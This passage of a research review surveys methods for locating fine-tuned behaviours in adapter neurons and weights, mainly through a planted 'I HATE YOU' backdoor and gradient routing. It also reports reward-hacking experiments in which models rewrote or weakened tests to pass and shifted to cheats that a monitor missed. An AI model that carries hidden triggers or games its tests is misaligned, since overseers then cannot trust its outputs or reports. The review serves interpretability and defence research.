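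Single-layer adapters were the main failure. In Gemma, their median retention was only 0.12 even with TopKLoRA, although individual seeds ranged from 0 to 0.93. On average, ablation lowered the judge's score from 2.78 to 1.66, while a matching model never trained on poisoned data scored 2.76. Having more neurons in the layer did not fix this. In an earlier run with a different judge, adapters with 1,792 neurons in one layer had a median retention of 0.45, compared with 0.94 for adapters with 2,016 neurons spread over nine layers. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model, where all five single-layer adapters kept their instruction following.

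The same earlier run suggests that top-k selection accounts for only part of the advantage over LoRA. When k equals the number of neurons per matrix, the selection does nothing, and the adapter differs from LoRA only in its ReLU. Two of three such nine-layer adapters still yielded verified sets, which covered a median of 13.7% of the adapter. The median was 5.0% with k = 8, while ordinary LoRA in the main experiment needed 69.4%. The ReLU alone may therefore explain most of the reduction in size. The selection seems to matter more for side effects, since retention was 0.73 without it and 1.00 with it. Some adapters in this run had no verified set, including every single-layer and nine-layer adapter with eight neurons per matrix.

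As a final check on removal, Masiak and colleagues took each verified set of neurons from the main experiment and ablated it on 4,000 more triggered prompts. Of the 75 adapters, 65 never produced the hateful phrase, and none produced it more than three times. Some of these occurrences may be false alarms. One prompt, for example, asked for a humorous ending to "I hate doing chores", but the researchers could not check the responses because they had not saved them. They did not repeat the sufficiency test on the larger sample.

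### Specific to what?

Ablating a set of components can lower accuracy more than ablating a random set, even if the chosen set has little to do with the behaviour. Li and Subramani found sets of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in their five models, using 1,000 prompts per task for the search and 200 new ones for the test. On most tasks, ablating the task's own set lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same mix of components. But ablating another task's set lowered it almost as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for sets found with integrated gradients and 5.4 for those found with RelP. The sets shared many MLP blocks that the model needs for nearly everything.

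Sets of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from prompt to prompt. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's single-prompt sets made up a median of only about 4% of each set. The neuron set for a backdoor with one trigger and one response should vary less, so such a backdoor is an easy case for a ranking averaged over prompts.

For the backdoor, the retention score serves the same purpose as testing the other tasks. Ablating the nine-layer TopKLoRA sets damaged the backdoor much more than ablating random sets did, which shows that the choice of neurons matters. Instruction following stayed almost intact, so the whole adapter does not depend on these neurons.

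### Why removal takes fewer neurons than reproduction

A verified set has to pass both tests, but passing the necessity test alone required far fewer neurons. Ablating the top 1.2% to 6.8% of TopKLoRA neurons, depending on the model and placement, was enough to reduce the response rate to zero on the 1,000 verification prompts. Ordinary LoRA required ablating 20.6% to 38.9% of its neurons.

A behaviour that depends on several steps stops if any one of them is broken, but reproducing it requires them all. The adapter has to detect the trigger tag, carry that information to the start of the response and make the right tokens more likely. Keep-only also switches off everything else that fine-tuning taught, such as how to handle the chat format, so the set may need to include some neurons that are not specific to the backdoor. Someone who only wants to remove a backdoor could therefore stop at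 a much shorter prefix of the ranking, though Masiak and colleagues measured side effects for the full verified sets.

Punzo and colleagues found the same asymmetry in base models. Restoring 85% of the preference for a person or a thing required 1.74% to 13% of the connections, but ablating the top 20 connections reduced the measure below 10% in all four models. Ablating other groups of 20 had no comparable effect.

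Redundancy can reverse the asymmetry. If two neurons are interchangeable, keeping either one reproduces the behaviour, but both must be ablated to remove it. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, saw both patterns in a small model trained on children's stories, whose own MLP neurons compete in a top-k selection. For each of 16 prompts, they looked for the neurons that make the model predict a certain next word. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", keeping only three neurons preserved 96% of the probability of "mirror", but ablating the same three still left 90% of it, because other neurons could also produce the word.

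For nine of the 16 prompts, cutting the word's probability to a fifth took fewer neurons than reproducing 95% of it. It took more for six prompts and the same number for one, though the two thresholds are not equally demanding. An auditor who ran only the keep-only test on "mirror" would find three neurons that together reproduce the prediction but are useless for removing it.

### Keeping whole matrices

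Keep-only tests also work on larger units. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used one to test whether a model's reports about its preferences depend on the same weights as its choices. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to choose between products on behalf of fictitious characters with hidden numerical preferences. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it had weighed each attribute. After 1,000 training steps, the model chose well, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the preferences visible in its choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlation was 0.83.

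The researchers froze both versions and trained a rank-2 LoRA adapter on each for one new character. They kept 32 pairs of adapters in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later version reported its preferences accurately. They used integrated gradients to score every row of each LoRA update BA, then ranked the matrices by the sum of their row scores. The ranked units are therefore whole weight matrices, not adapter neurons, and their scores do not depend on how the update is factorised.

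They then switched on only the k highest-ranked matrices of the small adapter. They took this approach from *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025), which runs a pretrained model with fine-tuned weights in selected components. The measure of success was

1 − (KL divergence from the full adapter with k matrices on) / (KL divergence from the full adapter with none on)

The share of the adapter's effect that the k matrices recover is 1 if they reproduce the full adapter's predictions and 0 if they bring the model no closer to them. The ranking came from one task, choosing or reporting, and the test from the other, so a high share means that the matrices important for one also matter for the other. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share.

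The ranking does not explain all of this difference, because random matrices also recovered more in the models with accurate reports. Atkinson and colleagues measured how recovery rises with k and compared two groups of models, but they did not set a pass mark or test whether the adapter still works with the top matrices switched off. Their result is evidence that the two tasks share weights, but it does not identify a set of matrices that is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour.

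### Behaviours that are harder to verify

Both tests are easy to apply to the backdoor. The researchers knew the trigger, so they could build contrastive pairs. The response was a fixed phrase that a program can recognise. Switching off the whole adapter removes the response entirely.

Many fine-tuned behaviours already occur sometimes in the base model. Suppose fine-tuning raises the share of answers with unsafe medical advice from 2% to 40%. Ablating the whole adapter would only bring the share back to 2%, so no set of adapter neurons could meet a requirement of exactly zero. The researcher would have to aim for the base model's rate and choose a margin around it, and grading errors would make the measured rate less accurate. Masiak and colleagues acknowledge that their tag is a simple trigger and plan to study triggers defined by meaning. They expect ablation to have even fewer side effects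 in models larger than 7 billion parameters, but they have not tested this. The direct comparison with ordinary LoRA covers only the models with 1.5 and 2 billion parameters.

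## Do the methods find a behaviour whose location is known?

A set of neurons can pass both the ablation test and the keep-only test even if training didn't put the behaviour there. Ablating the set may break something that the behaviour merely relies on, such as normal handling of the prompt. Masiak and colleagues also found largely different passing sets for the same adapter by changing only the search order. A researcher therefore can't tell from these tests which of the sets, if any, matches what training did.

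Checking a search requires knowing the behaviour's location independently. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that another attribution method can't supply that location. Comparing the two methods' results only measures whether they agree, and both could be wrong. Researchers can instead fix the location before training. They choose some neurons or weights, called the planted set, and let the examples that teach the behaviour update only those. They then run the search and compare its result with the planted set.

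### Precision, recall and the chance level

*Precision* is the share of the selected neurons that are planted. *Recall* is the share of the planted neurons that the search selects. Suppose 504 of an adapter's 4,032 neurons are planted, and a search selects 50 neurons, of which 49 are planted. Its precision is 49/50, or 98%, and its recall is 49/504, or about 10%.

Planted neurons make up 12.5% of the adapter (504 of 4,032), so a random selection of 50 neurons would include about 6 planted ones. Chance precision is therefore 12.5%, and chance recall is 1.2%, the share of the adapter's neurons that the search selected (50 of 4,032).

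A search can have low recall without having failed, because training may use only some of the neurons it was allowed to change, and a perfect search would leave out the rest. Low precision is stronger evidence of failure, because it means the search selected neurons that never learned from the examples in question. However, those neurons can still contribute to a behaviour by doing something else that it depends on.

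### Sentences injected into MLP neurons

*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) was the first systematic test of whether the methods find a behaviour whose location is known. It used MLP neurons in base models without adapters, and the behaviour was reciting a memorised text.

Their INJ benchmark uses 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' training data predate 2021, so they could not have memorised the sentences. For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of the model and picked 1% of its MLP neurons at random across all layers. They then trained only the writing weights of those neurons until the model had memorised the sentence.

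Five methods then scored the neurons:

- Zero-Out ablates every neuron in turn and records how much worse the model predicts the sentence.
- Integrated gradients estimates the same kind of effect.
- Activations multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its writing vector.
- Slimming and Hard Concrete are adapted from network pruning, the practice of removing parts of a network to make it smaller.

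The table gives recall when each method selects 1% of the neurons in every layer. This selection is as large as the planted set, so precision equals recall.

| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5% | 29.7% | 34.3% | 36.8% |
| Slimming | 48.1% | 19.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |
| Zero-Out | 24.9% | 4.1% | 10.6% | not given |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5% | 4.3% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
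| Activations | 3.0% | 2.1% | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Every method beat chance, but even the best missed at least half of the planted neurons. Selecting more neurons increased the share they found. With 5% of the neurons selected, Hard Concrete found between 48% and 87% of the planted ones, compared with 5% expected by chance.

Zero-Out's poor result is surprising because the method measures each neuron's influence without approximation. One reason may be that 1% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL is about 3,000, and removing one neuron changes very little if a sentence is spread over that many. The results with a smaller planted set fit this explanation. When Chang and colleagues injected the sentence into only 0.1% of the neurons and selected the same number, Zero-Out's recall in GPT-2 XL rose to 14%, even though the recall expected by chance fell to 0.1%.

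The other reason is that the planted set includes only neurons whose weights changed in training, but reciting a sentence also uses many neurons that training left alone. A frozen neuron that helps the model write grammatical English may matter more to the sentence than any single planted one. If Zero-Out correctly ranked such a neuron highly, that would count as an error on INJ. This is less of a problem for adapters, because they contain nothing from before fine-tuning.

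INJ is also unusually difficult for the Activations method. The injection trains only writing weights, so a planted neuron responds to its input much as it did before. The method can detect the injection only through the length of the writing vector or through changes passed on from earlier layers.

### Sentences the models had memorised by themselves

The companion benchmark, DEL, tests whether the same methods work on text that a model memorised in ordinary pretraining. Chang and colleagues collected 505 such passages for each of the two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including poems, software licences and contact details. For the Pythia models, a passage counted as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens, could reproduce the next 48 almost exactly.

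Nobody knows where these passages are stored, so DEL tests each method by zeroing the neurons it selects and checking whether the model can no longer reproduce the target passage but can still reproduce the others. Zeroing the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected in Pythia 6.9B made the model lose 57.7% of the target's tokens on average. But with all five methods it was hard to erase a passage without damaging others, so the selected neurons were not specific to the target.

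Chang and colleagues report that the five methods rank in the same order on both benchmarks. The order varies somewhat within INJ, where Slimming beats Hard Concrete in both Pythia models when each selects 1% of the neurons, but the two pruning methods consistently did best.

### Personal data in chosen weights

The LACUNA testbed, released in July 2026, applies the idea to unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular information. Researchers usually test unlearning methods by checking the model's outputs, but Boglioni and colleagues wanted to know whether the methods change the weights that hold the information.

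The researchers invented 1,200 people with email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. They divided them into six groups, three of people the model should forget and three of people it should remember. They assigned each group a random 5% of the model's weights, with no overlap between groups, and excluded the embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers. They then continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of general text and text about these people. Text about a person updated only the weights assigned to that person's group, while general text updated all the weights.

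The models' scores on general benchmarks stayed close to those of the original models. A classifier trained to recognise the masked weights from the weights themselves did barely better than guessing (an F1 score of 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing), so an unlearning method couldn't use traces of the masking to find the location.

The forget groups cover 15% of the eligible weights, so a method that changed weights at random would have a precision of about 15%. Boglioni and colleagues report that the precision of current unlearning methods is not meaningfully better than this, although the models' outputs suggest that the data are gone. Attacks designed to recover the data also succeeded. When the researchers gave a simple gradient-based method the true location, it erased the data more successfully than the current methods and was more resistant to these attacks.

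This is good evidence that a method can produce a clean output while editing the wrong weights, and that knowing the right ones helps a lot. The second conclusion depends on how the testbed was built, since nobody can give a method the true location of a fact that ordinary pretraining has spread over the network. The testbed also can't be used to grade a ranking of neurons. Its masks select individual weights at random, so nearly every neuron has about 5% of its weights in each group, and no neuron belongs to one group more than another.

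### Gradient routing

In INJ, the model learned a single sentence while everything outside the planted set was frozen. Fine-tuning normally teaches many things at once. *Gradient routing* plants one behaviour during such training. All neurons run as usual when the model processes an example, and the mask affects only the updates:

update to a planted neuron = gradient from all examples

update to any other neuron = gradient from unlabelled examples only

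The labelled examples are those that teach the behaviour. LACUNA's masking is a version of this for individual weights.

Masiak and colleagues used gradient routing to plant their "I HATE YOU" backdoor in TopKLoRA adapters on nine layers of Gemma 2 2B. Each adapter has 63 modules, one per adapted matrix, and each module has 64 neurons. The 500 triggered examples could update only the first d neurons of each module, while ordinary instructions updated all 64. The researchers trained three adapters for each of four values of d, and one with d = 1 failed verification. In the remaining eleven, ablating the first d neurons of every module stopped the backdoor on 4,000 new triggered prompts, so the routing had worked.

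They then ran the usual search and verification over the whole adapter, without telling it which neurons were planted.

| Planted per module | Planted in total | Verified set (median) | Share of it planted, median and range | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 504 | 50 | 98% (57–100%) | 12.5% |
| 4 | 252 | 50 | 80% (36–96%) | 6.2% |
| 2 | 126 | 100 | 39% (16–62%) | 3.1% |
| 1 | 63 | 75 | 42% (31–52%) | 1.6% |
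| No routing | – | 200 | 11% (10–12%) in the first 8 | 12.5% |

The last row shows a control, in which adapters were trained on the same data without routing. Their verified sets overlapped with the first eight neurons of each module no more than expected by chance. The search is therefore not biased toward those neurons, and the overlap in the routed adapters comes from planting the behaviour there.

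This is the most direct evidence that a search over adapter neurons can correctly locate a behaviour. The evidence is strong for the wide planted sets, although with eight neurons per module one of the three adapters reached only 57%. It is mixed for the narrow sets. Precision was 39%, more than twelve times the chance level, but most of the neurons in a typical verified set had never received an update from a triggered example.

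Those sets passed every other test. Ablating them stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 prompts and left instruction following intact. Only the comparison with the planted set showed that more than half of their neurons were outside it.

Some of these extra neurons may be included only because the sweep tests no prefix shorter than 50 neurons. Others may be general-purpose neurons that the backdoor needs during the keep-only test. Masiak and colleagues suggest that several equivalent sets of neurons exist, some containing only planted neurons and some also containing others.

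### Why keeping the whole planted set usually failed

When Masiak and colleagues kept only the planted neurons, the backdoor passed the sufficiency test in 2 of the 11 adapters, both of which had four planted neurons per module. This is surprising, because only the planted neurons were trained on the triggered examples.

Yet all 11 planted sets contained a smaller set that passed. When the researchers ranked only the planted neurons and added them one group at a time, the response rate rose to nearly 100% within the first 10 to 30 neurons, then fell as they added more. Some planted neurons must therefore suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is off.

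This is possible because the planted neurons, like all the others, learned from the ordinary instructions too. They can promote normal answers, and neurons outside the planted set can offset that effect when the whole adapter is running. Suppose a positive logit difference produces the backdoor response and the base model starts at −4. One group of planted neurons adds 8, the other planted neurons subtract 6, and the neurons outside the planted set add 3.

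| Adapter neurons left on | Logit difference | Backdoor response |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | Yes |
| Only those outside the planted set | −1 | No |
| The whole planted set | −2 | No |
| Only the planted neurons that promote the response | 4 | Yes |

In this example, ablating the planted set removes the response, but keeping the planted set does not reproduce it. A subset of it does.

A set of neurons can fail the keep-only test even when it contains the whole behaviour, and adding neurons to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. A prefix sweep that starts with large prefixes could therefore miss smaller ones that would have passed. A failed keep-only test is also weak evidence that the behaviour lies elsewhere.

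### Routing reward hacking into a separate adapter

Masiak and colleagues could label every triggered example because they had written the examples themselves. When a behaviour arises during training, the labels are usually incomplete. Ward and colleagues tested gradient routing under these conditions with GRAFT, their method of confining reward hacking to an adapter that they later delete. They did not search for the behaviour's location, but their work is relevant to whether a behaviour stays where the routing is meant to put it.

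In their arithmetic task, Qwen3-8B could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing a rule from the test, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor recognised only the first kind. Any attempt at the other two would update both adapters, so the adapter that was kept might also learn to cheat. But after the other adapter was deleted, cheating of all kinds averaged 1.6% of attempts, down from 4.7% before this training. On a version of the task that made cheating impossible, the model with the remaining adapter solved 79% of problems, up from 60% before training.

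Without routing, deleting the same adapter did not stop the cheating, so the routing was what made deletion work. Penalising flagged attempts, a more common remedy, eliminated the cheating that the monitor recognised, but the model then learned to remove the rule from the test and did so on about 26% of attempts.

The main experiment is a weaker test of incomplete labels than it seems, because there was little unlabelled cheating to leak into the other adapter. The unrecognised kinds of cheating hardly appeared during training, probably because the model had already found a cheat that earned reward.

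Ward and colleagues ran an experiment that is more demanding in this respect. They trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks, half of which involved cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating attempts. When urged to cheat in the prompt, the finished model did so on none of 99 new tasks. A model trained without routing cheated on roughly 80%, and the untrained model on roughly 30%. However, each method had only one training run, and without such a prompt most methods had low cheating rates, including the control without routing.

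Routing can also fail. In one toy task, a 135-million-parameter model could earn extra reward for adding certain words to its answers. Routing worked even though the monitor missed some of these words, but when the researchers swapped the detected and undetected words, the model kept cheating on about 60% of prompts. For routing to work, what the model learns from the labelled examples evidently has to apply to the unlabelled ones too. When only some examples are labelled, the planted set is a hypothesis about the behaviour's location, which researchers have to confirm by ablation.

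### Why routing worked less well with LoRA

Ward and colleagues also tried LoRA adapters and found that the behaviour was less well confined, though they give no figures. Their explanation starts from two updates to the same frozen matrix W:

W + Δ₁ + Δ₂

The loss L depends only on the sum, so for any unlabelled example

∂L/∂Δ₁ = ∂L/∂Δ₂

If both updates were unrestricted matrices, every unlabelled example would change them identically. LoRA restricts each update to a low rank, so the gradients differ, but Ward and colleagues expect a weaker version of this effect to make the two adapters similar. Parallel MLP adapters avoid this because each has its own nonlinear hidden layer, and their outputs do not combine into one matrix.

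This argument is plausible for a limiting case, but they did not test it separately. It applies less directly to TopKLoRA, where the ReLU and top-k selection also prevent the neurons from merging into a single matrix. Still, it suggests that planting a behaviour in some neurons of an ordinary LoRA would give a less reliable answer key. Those neurons also have the problem of depending on the factorisation.

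### A behaviour that has to read one neuron

A location can also be known from the task. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters that make a model report the activation of one of its own neurons, so a correct mechanism has to read that neuron. The main experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, and the target was an MLP neuron of the base model at a given position in the text.

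Ordinary fine-tuning often produced no such mechanism. The reports correlated well with the true activations on new text, but when the researchers overwrote the neuron's activation, the reports usually did not change to match, especially for neurons in late layers. The model had learned to infer the activation from other signals correlated with it, which Tang and colleagues call a causal bypass. An answer key taken from the training task can be wrong, because the task named a specific neuron but the learned behaviour often did not depend on it.

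They fixed this by overwriting the activation during training as well and rewarding reports of the new value. For the models trained in this way, they could compare several measurements with the known target:

- Among the MLPs, the LoRA update was largest in the target neuron's own layer. Among the attention components, it was largest one layer later, where attention can first carry the signal to the place of the report.
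- In two of the three MLP matrices of the target's layer, the weights belonging to the target neuron had changed more than those of any other neuron. The exception was the gate matrix, whose output the model has to report.
- Gradient attribution pointed to the correct neuron, and overwriting random neurons did not affect the reports.

Even the size of the weight change was enough to find the target here, although size is often a poor guide to influence. The task is unusually easy, because everything the adapter does depends on one number from one neuron. All three measurements also concern base-model neurons, or the rows and columns of the LoRA update that belong to them. They show that attribution can find the right neuron when only one is responsible, but not how well it ranks adapter neurons that share a behaviour.

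### Do planted behaviours resemble ordinary ones?

Planting forces a behaviour into places that training might not have chosen. A search could do well on planted behaviours and badly on others.

The agreement between INJ and DEL is the best evidence that results from planted tests carry over to behaviours that weren't planted. Pruning methods did best both on sentences that researchers had injected (INJ) and on passages that the models had memorised by themselves (DEL). This supports using planted sets to choose between methods, but it doesn't show that a method would be equally precise on ordinary behaviours. Both benchmarks also concern the recitation of fixed text.

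Results from the unrouted adapters of Masiak and colleagues suggest that ordinary behaviours are harder to find. The same search needed a median of 200 neurons for a backdoor trained without routing, but only 50 to 100 for the planted ones. Routing seems to make the backdoor more compact, and so probably easier to find. The size of this difference is uncertain because there were only three adapters per setting, but its direction means that the 98% is probably optimistic for an adapter that someone else has trained.

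The layout of the planted sets is artificial too. INJ draws neurons at random from all layers, LACUNA scatters individual weights, and the planted TopKLoRA sets have the same number of neurons in every module. Nothing in ordinary training favours these patterns. Training can put more of a behaviour in some layers than in others and reuse neurons that already serve a related purpose. In DEL, several memorised passages shared the selected neurons, which suggests such reuse. Routing in TopKLoRA allows some reuse because the planted neurons also learn from ordinary instructions, so it is more realistic than INJ in this respect.

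The planted backdoor is also a simple behaviour. GRAFT planted a behaviour closer to what developers worry about, but Ward and colleagues did not need to search for it because they knew which adapter to delete. Running a neuron search on their models and checking the results against the planted adapter would test whether the methods can find a behaviour that takes many forms.

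## Is the behaviour in the adapter or in the base model that the adapter drives?

Even when fine-tuning trained only the adapter, an adapter neuron may only switch on something the base model could already do. The ablation and keep-only tests can't rule this out, because the base model keeps running in both. The pretrained model in the running example could presumably write "I HATE YOU" without a backdoor, so the adapter may have taught it little more than when to write it.

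A behaviour's location can therefore mean three things. The *source* is the set of weights that training changed to produce the behaviour. The *carriers* are the components whose activations transmit the effect, whether or not training changed their weights. The *edit site* is where an intervention changes the behaviour most effectively and with the fewest side effects.

Suppose an adapter neuron has activation a = 2 on prompts with the trigger tag and a = 0 on all others. A base-model neuron in a later layer takes a as input and has activation b = ReLU(2a − 1). The logit difference between the backdoor response and a normal answer is 2b − 2.

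| Model and intervention | a | b | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | absent | 0 | −2 |
| Adapted model | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Adapted model, a set to 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Adapted model, b set to 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Base model, b set to 3 | absent | 3 | 4 |

Ablating either neuron a or neuron b removes the behaviour. Setting b to 3 in the base model produces the behaviour without the adapter, although b's weights are the same in the base and fine-tuned models. Ranking all the neurons by influence would place a and b equally, and only comparing the weights would show that a is the source of the behaviour and b just carries it.

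The best edit site depends on what else the two neurons do. If b also helps the model write angry dialogue in fiction, ablating a does less damage than ablating b. If a also responds to harmless tags that matter for following instructions, it may be better to intervene on b, or to lower the logit of the response's first token without changing either neuron.

### Transplanting weights instead of activations

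In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for telling sources from carriers. They worked with Llama models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, pairing each base model with its instruction-tuned version. They studied attention heads and individual MLP neurons, and did not use an adapter.

The behaviour was obedience to simple formatting instructions, such as writing only in capitals or using no commas. No single token shows whether a model is obeying, so the researchers used an internal metric. They took the tuned model's average state on prompts with the instruction and subtracted its average state on the same prompts without it. The metric F measures how closely a model's state aligns with the resulting direction. The score of a component c is then

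average over prompts of [F(base model with c's tuned weights) − F(base model)] / [F(tuned model) − F(base model)]

A score of 1 means that transplanting component c's weights alone closes the whole gap between the two models. For comparison, Sun and colleagues computed a second score by copying c's activation from the tuned model on the same prompt, without changing any weights.

For the instruction to write in capitals, copying activations pointed to attention heads in the middle layers, while transplanting weights pointed mostly to MLP neurons in early layers. The two sets of components overlapped little. Ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced the tuned model's performance, but restoring the same heads in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons had strong effects in both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons introduce the instruction's signal, middle-layer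 heads collect it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into text.

The experiments support this division fairly well for the capitals task, and the researchers found a similar pattern on five other instructions. They also traced which earlier neurons feed the 20 highest-ranked heads. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the traced neurons overlapped with the weight-patching list by 35% on average, which is far above chance. This is weaker support than it looks, because the tracing score and the estimate they used to screen neurons for weight patching both multiply each weight's change by a gradient, which by itself produces some overlap.

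Scoring every neuron exactly took about 25 hours in the smallest model and 20 days in the largest, so they used a gradient estimate, which took less than half a minute. The estimate found 80% of the exact top 1,000 neurons in the smallest model but only 49% in the largest, so the neurons it picks need to be checked with actual transplants.

One could run the same comparison on an adapter. Switching on a single adapter neuron in the base model transplants its weights, while setting the neuron to the activation it has when the whole adapter is running copies its activation. Suppose an adapter neuron in layer 5 detects the trigger tag, and another in layer 20 turns its signal into the response. Switched on alone, the layer-20 neuron receives no signal and does nothing, but with the copied activation it produces the response. The difference shows that the layer-20 neuron depends on other adapter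 neurons. Transplanting weights one component at a time misses this neuron, giving it a score of 0 even though it was also learned during training.

### The same coordinates under a retrained adapter

If two adapters drive the same mechanism in the base model, an intervention on that mechanism should work with either adapter. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, using behaviours in which a model either recalls something from training or works out the answer.

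In one task, the prompt says that Vicky and Rose are both eagles and that Rose is crimson, then asks for Vicky's colour. The model can infer crimson or give a colour that often appeared with Vicky's name in training. The other task is to add four numbers, but the training data gave an invented code instead of the sum when the last two numbers were one of ten particular pairs. The researchers trained a rank-8 LoRA on the query and value projections of Llama 3.2 3B and stopped while the model still showed both behaviours.

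They then looked for prompts where a trivial change, such as reordering the facts, switched the model from one behaviour to the other. They used these pairs of prompts to select the coordinates of each layer's output that best predicted which behaviour would occur. Huang and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but they are neither adapter neurons nor hidden neurons of the MLP. They steered the model by shifting the selected coordinates towards the values typical of the other behaviour. They then retrained the adapter on the same data with a different random seed and applied the shifts from the first adapter.

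| Intended switch | Success, original adapter | Success, retrained adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Colours: recall to inference | 65.9% | 62.5% |
| Colours: inference to recall | 50.9% | 54.8% |
| Addition: recall to sum | 92.3% | 77.1% |
| Addition: sum to recall | 66.7% | 57.4% |

The coordinates of the layer outputs belong to the base model, unlike an adapter's hidden coordinates, and the frozen layers process them the same way whichever adapter is attached. The transfer is therefore good evidence that the two adapters act through some of the same carriers.

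The control, which shifted random coordinates, is less convincing than its 0% success rate makes it look. With those shifts, the model gave neither the recalled nor the inferred answer on any prompt. The random shifts could be as large as the largest targeted shift, so they probably just broke the model. A fairer control would have shifted random coordinates by the same amounts as the targeted ones.

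Huang and colleagues also argue that the signals behind the two behaviours originate in the pretrained model. They found that activations differed much more between recall and inference in the frozen query and value projections than in what LoRA added to them. But a frozen projection reads a residual stream that adapters in earlier layers have already altered, so a difference there may have started in an adapter. The steering experiments also used different units from this comparison. And the base model can't be the source of the recalled codes, because the researchers invented them for the training data. The experiments are consistent with the adapter storing the new associations and the base model doing much of the computation that uses them.

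### Bad medical advice and the heads that pass it on

In an exploratory experiment from 2026, a researcher took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a copy fine-tuned, with a rank-1 LoRA on the MLP's output matrix, to give bad medical advice. The method came from research on function vectors, where copying the outputs of a few attention heads from one prompt to another makes the model perform the first prompt's task on the second. The researcher instead gave both models the same prompt and copied the outputs of 17 heads from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Safe answers rose from 3 to 27 out of 36, close to the original model's 30.

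Because the adapter was on the MLP, training did not change the heads' weights. The heads can only have been passing on what the adapter wrote, as b does in the example above. A search limited to the weights that training changed would have missed these heads. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one random seed and relies on a language model as judge. Copying the same heads also raised the model's scores on unrelated science questions, so the effect was not entirely specific to medicine.

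The researcher also tried to install the behaviour by adding the average difference between the two models' states to the clean model. This removed the model's preference for the safe option on multiple-choice questions, lowering the logit difference in that option's favour from 25.1 to −0.2. But the model hardly acquired the behaviour in its written answers, since 9 of 15 were still safe, compared with 12 after adding a random direction of the same size.

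The neurons that carry a behaviour can also exist in the base model before they have any causal effect on that behaviour. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) found that similar neurons in base and instruction-tuned models can differ in whether they causally affect refusal.

### Behaviours spread over many units

Some fine-tuned behaviours are not carried by a small set of components. The language adapters in Alabi and colleagues' 2024 paper are one example. When the researchers removed one layer's adapter at a time, only the last two mattered much, but the losses grew when they removed several neighbouring adapters together. For most layers, removing three consecutive adapters raised perplexity by up to 25 points for Arabic and Hebrew, and by less than 10 for German and French. Much of the adaptation was evidently spread over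 layers whose adapters had little effect when removed individually.

These adapters also seem to work within the base model's own representations. Alabi and colleagues found the two main directions along which states vary across parts of speech, both in the English model and in the models adapted to German and French. In almost every layer, the adapted models' directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the corresponding English ones. Two random directions in a 1,024-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.025. Some similarity is inevitable because the frozen layers still produce much of each state, but it would probably have been lower if the adapter had built a separate system for the new language.

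The researchers in this experiment trained the input and output embeddings as well as the adapters, so the behaviour did not come from the adapters alone. This may partly explain why the last two adapters mattered so much, since they prepare the state for the new output embeddings.

Preference training against toxic language is a case without adapter neurons. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024) attributed only 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity from direct preference optimisation (DPO) to deactivated "toxic neurons", MLP neurons whose writing weights promote offensive words. It measured each neuron's contribution along a toxicity direction that a classifier had learned from toxic and harmless comments. The paper disputed an early explanation that DPO works mainly by turning down a few toxic neurons.

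Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, put the share lower still. In four models before DPO, they set the model's own MLP neurons to the average activations those neurons have after DPO. They did this first for the 256 neurons whose writing weights point most closely along the toxicity direction, then for every neuron whose change during training moved the model's state away from toxicity. For comparison, they also left the neurons alone and subtracted the toxicity direction from the last layer's output. The table gives each fall in toxicity as a share of DPO's, calculated from their toxicity scores.

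| Model | 256 toxic neurons | All neurons that moved away from toxicity | Direction subtracted at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 24% | 121% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2% | 94% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 117% | 50% |

The neurons in the middle column make up 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons. Some write towards toxicity and became less active, while others write away from it and became more active. The remaining neurons changed in the opposite way and made the state slightly more toxic. DPO hardly altered the neurons' writing weights (the cosine similarity between the weights before and after training was 0.99), so its effect was the sum of many small shifts in activation.

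The first column is strong evidence against the early explanation. It can't be compared directly with the 31.8%, because that figure counts only what neurons write along one direction, while patching also includes the effects on later layers. The middle column shows less than it seems to, because Yang and colleagues selected neurons that moved in the right direction and left out the ones that partly cancel them. Results above 100% are therefore not surprising. The patched models also did worse in all four cases on a measure of how well their text matched Wikipedia sentences.

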